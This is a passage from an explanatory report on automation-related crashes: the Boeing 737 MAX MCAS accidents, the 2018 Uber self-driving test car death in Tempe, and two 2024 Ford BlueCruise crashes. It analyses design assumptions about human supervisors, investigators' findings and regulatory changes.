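The captain then asked the first officer to take over. In the published extracts from the voice recording, the captain does not mention the trimming he had been doing. Over the next minute MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 8, 3, 8 and 4 seconds. The first officer responded with 1, 5, 2 and 2 seconds of nose-up trim, while pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. The recording ends 18 seconds later.

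### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to flip the cutout switches and leave them that way for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, took part in the Ethiopian-led investigation and thinks a bird probably broke the sensor. The stick shaker started, and the captain tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot, but when it engaged, it stayed on for only 33 seconds. The autothrottle failed to leave its take-off setting, and the crew did not reduce thrust.

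MCAS activated when the flaps came up and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force but used the trim switches for only two seconds. After the second activation began, he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled that activation but not the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches, then used them about half a minute after MCAS first activated.

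The same action had saved the earlier Lion Air flight, and it did stop MCAS. But it also disconnected the trim switches while the stabiliser was at 2.3, still far too nose-down. The crew tried the hand wheel and found it did not work. The aircraft was soon flying faster than its 340-knot limit, and the BEA believes that the speed and the uncorrected trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time.

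### Boeing's argument that the failure was acceptable

Boeing had considered an unwanted MCAS activation during the design of the MAX. Put together from the assumptions and conclusions that the NTSB lists, its reasoning was roughly this:

1. Pilots would readily recognise the failure, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the column would become heavier, or the aircraft would leave its path.
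2. They would respond immediately by pulling back and re-trimming, which would not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. If the movement continued, they would identify it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for that.
4. The hazard was therefore "major", a class for failures that may reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. The classes above it are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

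The class determined how strict the equipment's safety requirements were. If a failure happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and a crash from it must be rarer than once in a billion hours, pilots must save the aircraft at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. A few simulator sessions can't show that pilots are that reliable.

Boeing applied to MCAS the same assumptions it already used for flight controls on all its models. They were consistent with FAA guidance, and the FAA accepted the resulting classification.

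To check that pilots would recognise the failure, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots did not get the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts. On flight 610 those warnings began two minutes before MCAS did, so the crew already had a problem to work on, with its own checklist, when the stabiliser moved.

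Two of the signs were also less distinctive than Boeing assumed. The trim wheel often moves by itself during a climb because the speed trim system turns it. A heavy column was harder to interpret while the stick shaker was warning of a stall, because pilots learn to respond to a stall by lowering the nose. The captain who landed safely needed three activations to conclude that the stabiliser was at fault, even though he had already worked out that his own instruments were wrong.

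Boeing also relied on FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The captains first trimmed the nose up about 11 seconds after MCAS started on flight 610 and about 12 seconds after it started on flight 302. These times somewhat overstate the delay, since a pilot may pull on the column before reaching for the trim switches. Both crews eventually pulled with more than 75 pounds of force, the most that US rules allow in certification tests for a brief two-handed pull.

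The third assumption was that pilots would identify a runaway stabiliser, which Boeing's own wording limited to "continuous" movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, stopped, and then started again after the pilot had trimmed. To a pilot, this could look like a series of disturbances that each went away when corrected. A pilot could control one activation from a balanced state with the column alone, but AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not look at repeated false activations.

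Boeing kept the same classification when it made MCAS more powerful in 2016. Its pilots tried the stronger, low-speed version in the simulator and rated an unwanted activation as "minor". Its engineers still considered the high-speed case, where MCAS remained weak, the worst one. That may have been reasonable for a single movement with no other alerts, but both accidents began at low altitude soon after take-off, with repeated movements and several alerts.

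The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed went through several activations before following the runaway stabilizer procedure.

### How much was the crews' doing?

The NTSB's report covered certification, and the agency stressed in its press release that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in December 2022, led to a dispute because it omitted that subject. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB (2022) then published its comments on the draft because the Ethiopians had left them out of the final version. The BEA also objected and asked Ethiopia to append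 the BEA's comments to the report.

The BEA argues that the crew's inadequate actions contributed to the crash, especially those before MCAS first activated. The procedures for the stick shaker and the airspeed alert both included disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. Neither pilot mentioned the airspeed or altitude alerts, and the BEA thinks they probably never saw them. The first officer had only 300 flight hours and seems to have been overwhelmed. The airline had sent pilots the new information about MCAS through a tablet system that did not let it check whether they had understood.

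The BEA's point about the trim switches is well supported. If the captain had used them to cancel both activations before the crew disconnected the motor, the aircraft would have been much easier to hold level. Crews who later flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim until the column felt light. But these crews probably expected the failure, so their reactions are weak evidence of what a surprised crew would do.

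Lion Air's crew and maintenance staff made mistakes too. Indonesian investigators listed the sensor's undetected miscalibration and the missing log entries among the contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. They also listed the pilots' weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication, which instructors had noted during earlier training. The captain of flight 610 had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at 4 a.m. for a flight not on his original schedule.

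Boeing's argument fails even if all of these criticisms are correct. A design that depends on pilots to make a failure harmless depends on the pilots airlines actually employ, including tired and inexperienced ones. The flight that landed safely shows that a crew could save the aircraft, but that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the dive while the captain was looking for the handbook. One success in three flights is too small a sample to estimate a correction rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the very high rate the design needed.

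### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for about 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted. The readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees on the two accident flights, so this change alone would have prevented the repeated MCAS activations on both.

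Boeing also limited the harm MCAS can do if both sensors give similar false readings. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack is high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. So even a pilot who doesn't understand what is happening can keep control. The FAA required simulator training on MCAS before pilots could fly the aircraft again, and Boeing made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX.

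These changes remove much of the danger without requiring pilots to diagnose the fault, but a faulty sensor can still confuse them by setting off the stick shaker and making the speed and altitude readings disagree. In its 2019 report, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear at once.

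Congress took up some of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act directs the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs. It also requires newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to deal with first. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety and replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had followed for MCAS.

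The MAX's cockpit does not meet the Act's alerting requirement, and Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, as the deadline approached. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions on condition that the MAX fleet gets another source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to make these changes to aircraft already in service.

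## The Uber test car crash in Tempe (2018): a pedestrian detected but not recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing self-driving software on public roads. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds.

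Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to deal with what its automation handled badly. But the MAX pilots had several alerts at once, while Vasquez got her only warning a fifth of a second before the collision.

The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

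| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 6 | 44 | – | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg. The software predicts no path for her. |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The software treats her as stationary. |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | The software still treats her as stationary. |
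| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | The software predicts that she will travel along the lane to the car's left. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or other, alternating | The prediction alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane. |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | The software treats her as stationary again. |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | The software predicts that she will travel along the left lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | She is partly in the car's lane. The software treats her as stationary and plans to steer around her. |
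| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. A one-second delay begins. |
| about 1 | – | Bicycle | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | The delay ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software. |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

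### How the software lost track of her

The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined the object's likely goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. The software then used this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict the object's path. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car would slow down or steer around the object.

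When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history and treated it as if it had only just appeared, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed they would stay still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

For most of the approach, the software therefore treated Herzberg as stationary each time it changed her label. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking towards the car's path the whole time, but both predictions placed her outside it until she was partly in the car's lane. The software predicted that she would travel in the car's own lane only after the last change of label, 1.2 seconds before impact.

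The design also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software would not give a pedestrian there the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label, and it never labelled her one. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk too, which is hard to follow because in its own description of the software, crosswalks affect the predicted path and not the label.

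Uber knew that people jaywalked on roads like this. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

A driver can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Someone who sees a dark shape moving from left to right can tell from two glances that it is heading into their lane, and slow down. If they first take it for a car and then for a bicycle, they still remember where it was a moment ago. The error looks so absurd because the car had found the object in time and measured its position repeatedly, which is most of what a person would need to avoid it.

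Vasquez could not have seen this error directly, even if she had been watching closely. The tablet in front of her showed the route and the car's movement, but it did not show that the software kept reclassifying an object ahead. Her only clue would have been that the car was not slowing down for someone in the road.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it held back from braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The company worried that the unfinished software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert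 the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after a second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, since false alarms are normal in a system under development. But it objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, leaving little besides the operator to protect people on the road.

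Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented this collision. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software had detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

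Uber had replaced Volvo's working pedestrian braking system with software that was worse at avoiding a crash like this one. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at roughly 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, repeated the conditions on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

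### What the operator was doing

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds.

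Her video service account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view ahead, and could still have stopped in time if the operator had braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds. Investigators who visited at night found the street lighting good enough. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though she was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

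This estimate may be a little generous, because it is based on how a driver would respond. Unlike a driver, an operator who sees someone in the road has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself, and Uber expected its operators to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent. Waiting even a second would have used up about half of the 1.9 seconds. Still, an operator watching the road would have had a chance to slow the car.

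### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that, ideally, the one in the driver's seat called out obstacles and signs while the other checked on a laptop whether the system had detected them. This routine gave both people a reason to keep looking and let them compare what the system detected with what a person saw.

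Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded problems on the new tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet made the work simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the change was meant to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. A second operator might not have noticed the changing labels within six seconds, but could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

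Uber had few other ways to find out whether a lone operator was paying attention. The cameras recorded everything, but managers rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They also did not check on operators in real time, because, one supervisor told Wired, they did not want operators to feel spied on. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them. With so few checks, the number who broke it was probably higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez, who received a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

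### Who was responsible?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures to prevent their complacency. It attributed all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it linked to the methamphetamine in her blood.

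The criminal case was limited to Vasquez. Streetsblog California (2019) reported that prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates objected to holding only the person behind the wheel to account, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The offence was a felony that the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

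Vasquez's defenders can argue that Uber gave her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had called unrealistic. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring. On the night of the crash, the system alerted Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by naming her as the cause.

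Other operators also struggled once they were alone. According to Wired, Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light on his first solo day in Pittsburgh and reported himself. The footage showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the company's poster against phone use, lost his job for photographing a plane's vapour trail. Both said they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Google had a similar problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars on their commutes typed on their phones and even slept. It ended the experiment within weeks.

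Some people at Uber saw the danger before the crash. Its trainers were uneasy about the switch to one operator per car, at a time when managers were pressing staff to "crush miles". Five days beforehand, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to ask for a second operator in every car.

One can reply that Vasquez knew what the job was and accepted pay for it. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, and managers let them take breaks when they needed to. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* describes training that covered the phone ban and posters beside the drivers' lounge that repeated it. Vasquez had signed a form agreeing to follow the programme's rules. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed that she knew the ban applied, though he also called the crash predictable.

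The reply is fairly strong as a judgement on Vasquez. Research on vigilance explains why attention drifts during a long, dull drive, but she put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off. Months of uneventful laps may have made that seem safe, but she still chose to do it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal post, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The question is fair for the alert, which came far too late, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one.

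The reply is a much weaker defence of Uber. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe and already knew that some of them used their phones, yet its design depended on all of them to keep watching. The NTSB could therefore find, without contradiction, both that Vasquez's inattention caused the crash and that Uber should have expected some operators to behave as she did.

### What Uber and others changed

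Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had made several changes to the software:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
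- It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a crash.
- Volvo's own warning and braking systems stayed on, after Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

Uber ran data from the crash through a later version of the software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the result does not show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped by itself. Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, not at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

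Each car again carried two people, whom Uber now called "mission specialists". The one behind the wheel could drive for no more than four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera, similar to those in some consumer cars with driver assistance, sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The second person recorded problems and helped watch the road.

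Some other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, already used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that called for a second person in test cars on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, or extra training for a lone operator. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. It was voluntary, but by late 2019 all developers testing in the state were using two people. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, and other companies could still test there with a single operator, as Uber had done.

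## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes (2024): stopped cars that neither the system nor the driver braked for

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars hit stopped cars on American highways at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people in total. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, and their recorders show that neither the system nor the driver braked or steered to avoid either crash. The drivers were using a product on general sale, whereas the operator in the Tempe crash was paid by Uber to watch unfinished software.

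BlueCruise is *partial driving automation (Level 2)*, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and remain responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on highways that Ford has mapped and approved. The car also has a *driver monitoring system*, sensors and software that assess whether the driver is paying attention and issue warnings if not. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

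The table gives the main facts from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | The driver of the stopped car | The drivers of two stopped cars |
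| Clear view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic blocked it |
| Last warning to watch the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, according to the camera | Mostly on the central screen | On the windscreen throughout |
| Driver's alcohol level | No signs of intoxication | Estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL |

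In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. Investigators could not find out why, though its driver had about four times Texas's legal alcohol limit for driving. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman in a Chevrolet came upon the Honda and changed lanes quickly, though she said she did not jerk the wheel. The Ford hit the Honda between 5 and 15 seconds later, by her estimates, and she saw the crash in her mirror. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

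In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford reached the Elantra about two seconds after the Genesis passed it. The Prius driver was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver was getting out.

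### Why the car did not brake

Three systems in the Mach-E could have responded to a stopped car: the adaptive cruise control that BlueCruise uses to manage speed, a forward collision warning, and automatic emergency braking.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so a car that they detect braking to a halt in a queue does not count. A driver who has watched BlueCruise stop behind traffic many times may therefore reasonably conclude that it stops for stopped cars.

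Ford's reason was the risk of false braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but signs, overpasses and bridge supports also reflect its signal. At high speed the car has to identify an obstacle from far away, where it is more likely to choose the wrong object. A car passes far more signs and bridges than stopped cars in its lane, so even a low error rate could make most of its sudden stops needless, and each one could cause a crash behind it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped completely on freeways before fatal impacts. If their software stopped them without cause, those crashes show the danger of false braking.

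Emergency braking had no such speed cutoff, but it required the highest confidence level from the camera and radar combined. The Philadelphia car's log shows that two seconds before impact, the sensors were still tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they registered no vehicle at all. They detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, with a confidence of zero. The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar. The collision warning had a lower threshold, and the system requested one in the last fifth of a second, too late to help. The equivalent recorder in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash.

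Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake for a stationary car at highway speed at night. Nobody had required them to do so, and when Ford built these cars, emergency braking tests with a stopped car went up to only 25 mph in America and about 50 mph in Europe. The Mach-E did well in both.

Drivers had little chance of learning about this limit, because the owner's manual does not say that the cruise control ignores stationary cars above 65 mph. The manual says that emergency braking works up to the car's top speed but may not detect vehicles at night without tail lights, and that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". The NTSB nevertheless concludes that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities played no part in either crash. That is hard to accept, because investigators could not establish how well the Philadelphia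 driver knew BlueCruise, and the San Antonio driver could have read the whole manual without finding out about the 65 mph rule.

### How a fifth of a second counted as attention

The monitoring system classified drivers as distracted if they looked away from the road for more than 5 straight seconds, and then showed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, the warnings grew more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped. But the 5-second timer reset whenever the camera registered a look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds.

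The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive the whole time, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, recommends, but together they were dangerous because he watched the road for only one second of the five.

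Such brief looks probably don't give a driver enough time to recognise a stopped car on an empty highway. At night, a driver can tell that a car ahead is stationary mainly from how fast its image grows, which takes time to see. Drivers are also more likely to miss a hazard they don't expect. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and missed sudden and obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard.

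The system had also detected him looking away for at least five seconds twice, and warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead and in plain view. He needed a little over 200 feet to stop, based on the NTSB's braking assumptions. He presumably looked up, since no stronger warning followed, but he soon went back to the screen. A better timer would have warned him sooner or more often, but it is less clear that he would have responded differently.

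Euro NCAP, Europe's main car-rating programme, requires a stricter system for its top rating. The system must warn drivers when they look away for 3 seconds, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds, so this driver's last three glances at the road were too short to reset it. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That estimate is somewhat too high, because most of the look away that triggered the first warning must have happened before those 30 seconds began. The recorded looks away still total at least 10 seconds, just enough to reach Euro NCAP's threshold.

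### The test with a phone

The Philadelphia driver's data looked better. For the last five seconds before impact, the camera placed her gaze on the windscreen, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. The one photograph it took, two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. But her left hand is holding a dark, rectangular object, mostly out of the frame, at the top of the wheel.

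In November 2024 investigators tested whether a phone held there could fool the system. At a Ford site, they seated a stand-in (the "exemplar driver"), about three inches taller than the woman in the crash, in a parked 2022 Mach-E. They adjusted the steering column and his posture until the live camera picture matched the photograph. He then looked at a phone and several markers while investigators noted where the system registered his gaze.

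When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, the system correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. It was also generally accurate for the markers on the windscreen and just below it. But when he held the phone above the wheel and looked at it, the system placed his gaze on the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera on the steering column could follow the direction of his eyes, but it could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the glass.

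A test with one man in a parked car is enough to show that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't prove that the driver was reading a phone. Her phone records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at impact. Investigators never got access to the phone, so they couldn't check whether she was using other apps. The NTSB concludes only that the system "would have permitted" her to use the phone unnoticed. Elsewhere it suggests that she held the phone in the blind spot to avoid warnings, but a single photograph cannot establish that.

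The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it. These drivers are harder for a camera to detect than drivers using phones, because a driver who is waiting for the car to brake looks just like one who is paying attention.

### Overreliance, alcohol, speed and distraction

In the headline announcing its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The evidence for this is much stronger for the San Antonio crash than for the Philadelphia crash.

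The San Antonio driver was only about 5 mph over the limit. A police officer checked him for intoxication at the scene and found no signs of it, although nobody tested his blood. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The remaining explanation is distraction, which the camera recorded. Overreliance may not explain the distraction, since people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. The best evidence for overreliance is that he looked away twice for at least five seconds in about half a minute, which would be difficult for someone steering by hand at 75 mph. He had also owned the car since it was new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, long enough to learn to trust it.

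The Philadelphia crash had several overlapping causes. Based on a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol had been roughly twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but at a level that could come from recent use or, in a frequent user, from much earlier use. Ford had designed the monitoring system to detect distraction, not impairment, so it could not have helped with either alcohol or cannabis.

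Speed mattered in at least three ways. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5. The cruise control's 65 mph cutoff would not have applied, and emergency braking would have been working at a speed at which the Mach-E had done well in European tests. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require it. Even with the feature on, drivers could go up to 20 mph over the limit, so she could still have driven at 65.

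The NTSB says she had adequate opportunity to avoid the crash, but its analysis supports this only for an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit. She was travelling at 72 mph, and the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from her until the Genesis swerved. Her car saved only two seconds of tracking data, so investigators could not tell how long she had to react.

The evidence of overreliance is weaker, consisting of the warning 26 seconds before impact and what was probably a phone. The log also records her eyes as off the road at about 77 mph in the seconds before she switched BlueCruise on. Ford designed the camera to monitor drivers only while BlueCruise is running, so those entries may be unreliable, but if they are correct, she was distracted before she turned it on. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers account for about 30% of US road deaths, and most of those drivers had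 no hands-free system. Still, BlueCruise kept her car in its lane at 72 mph when she was unfit to drive.

### Ford's position

Ford says that BlueCruise does not replace the driver. In the manual, it tells owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times and says the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care and attention." Ford told the NTSB that its approach to braking balances missed hazards against false detections and is consistent with the rest of the industry.

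This is a correct description of Level 2. The industry standard that defines the levels states that such systems will fail to recognise some events and that the driver must handle them. Ford also did more than some competitors to keep drivers supervising the system. The NTSB credits it with monitoring drivers by camera instead of relying only on the force of their hands on the wheel, and with limiting hands-free driving to suitable highways. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, both rated BlueCruise favourably against other systems.

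But the argument relies on the driver doing something difficult. BlueCruise handles the ordinary parts of a highway journey and leaves the driver to handle a rare event that the manual does not clearly describe. As on flight 1951, the only sign of the machine's error is that something fails to happen. A BlueCruise driver can notice that the car should be braking only by seeing the obstacle first, which is work the system appears to have taken over.

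The NTSB does not think warnings in a manual can solve this. It cites Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), who surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says that manufacturers often call automation the solution to road deaths. She agrees about one kind of automation, forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking. The IIHS found that rear-end crashes fell by 50% in vehicles with both.

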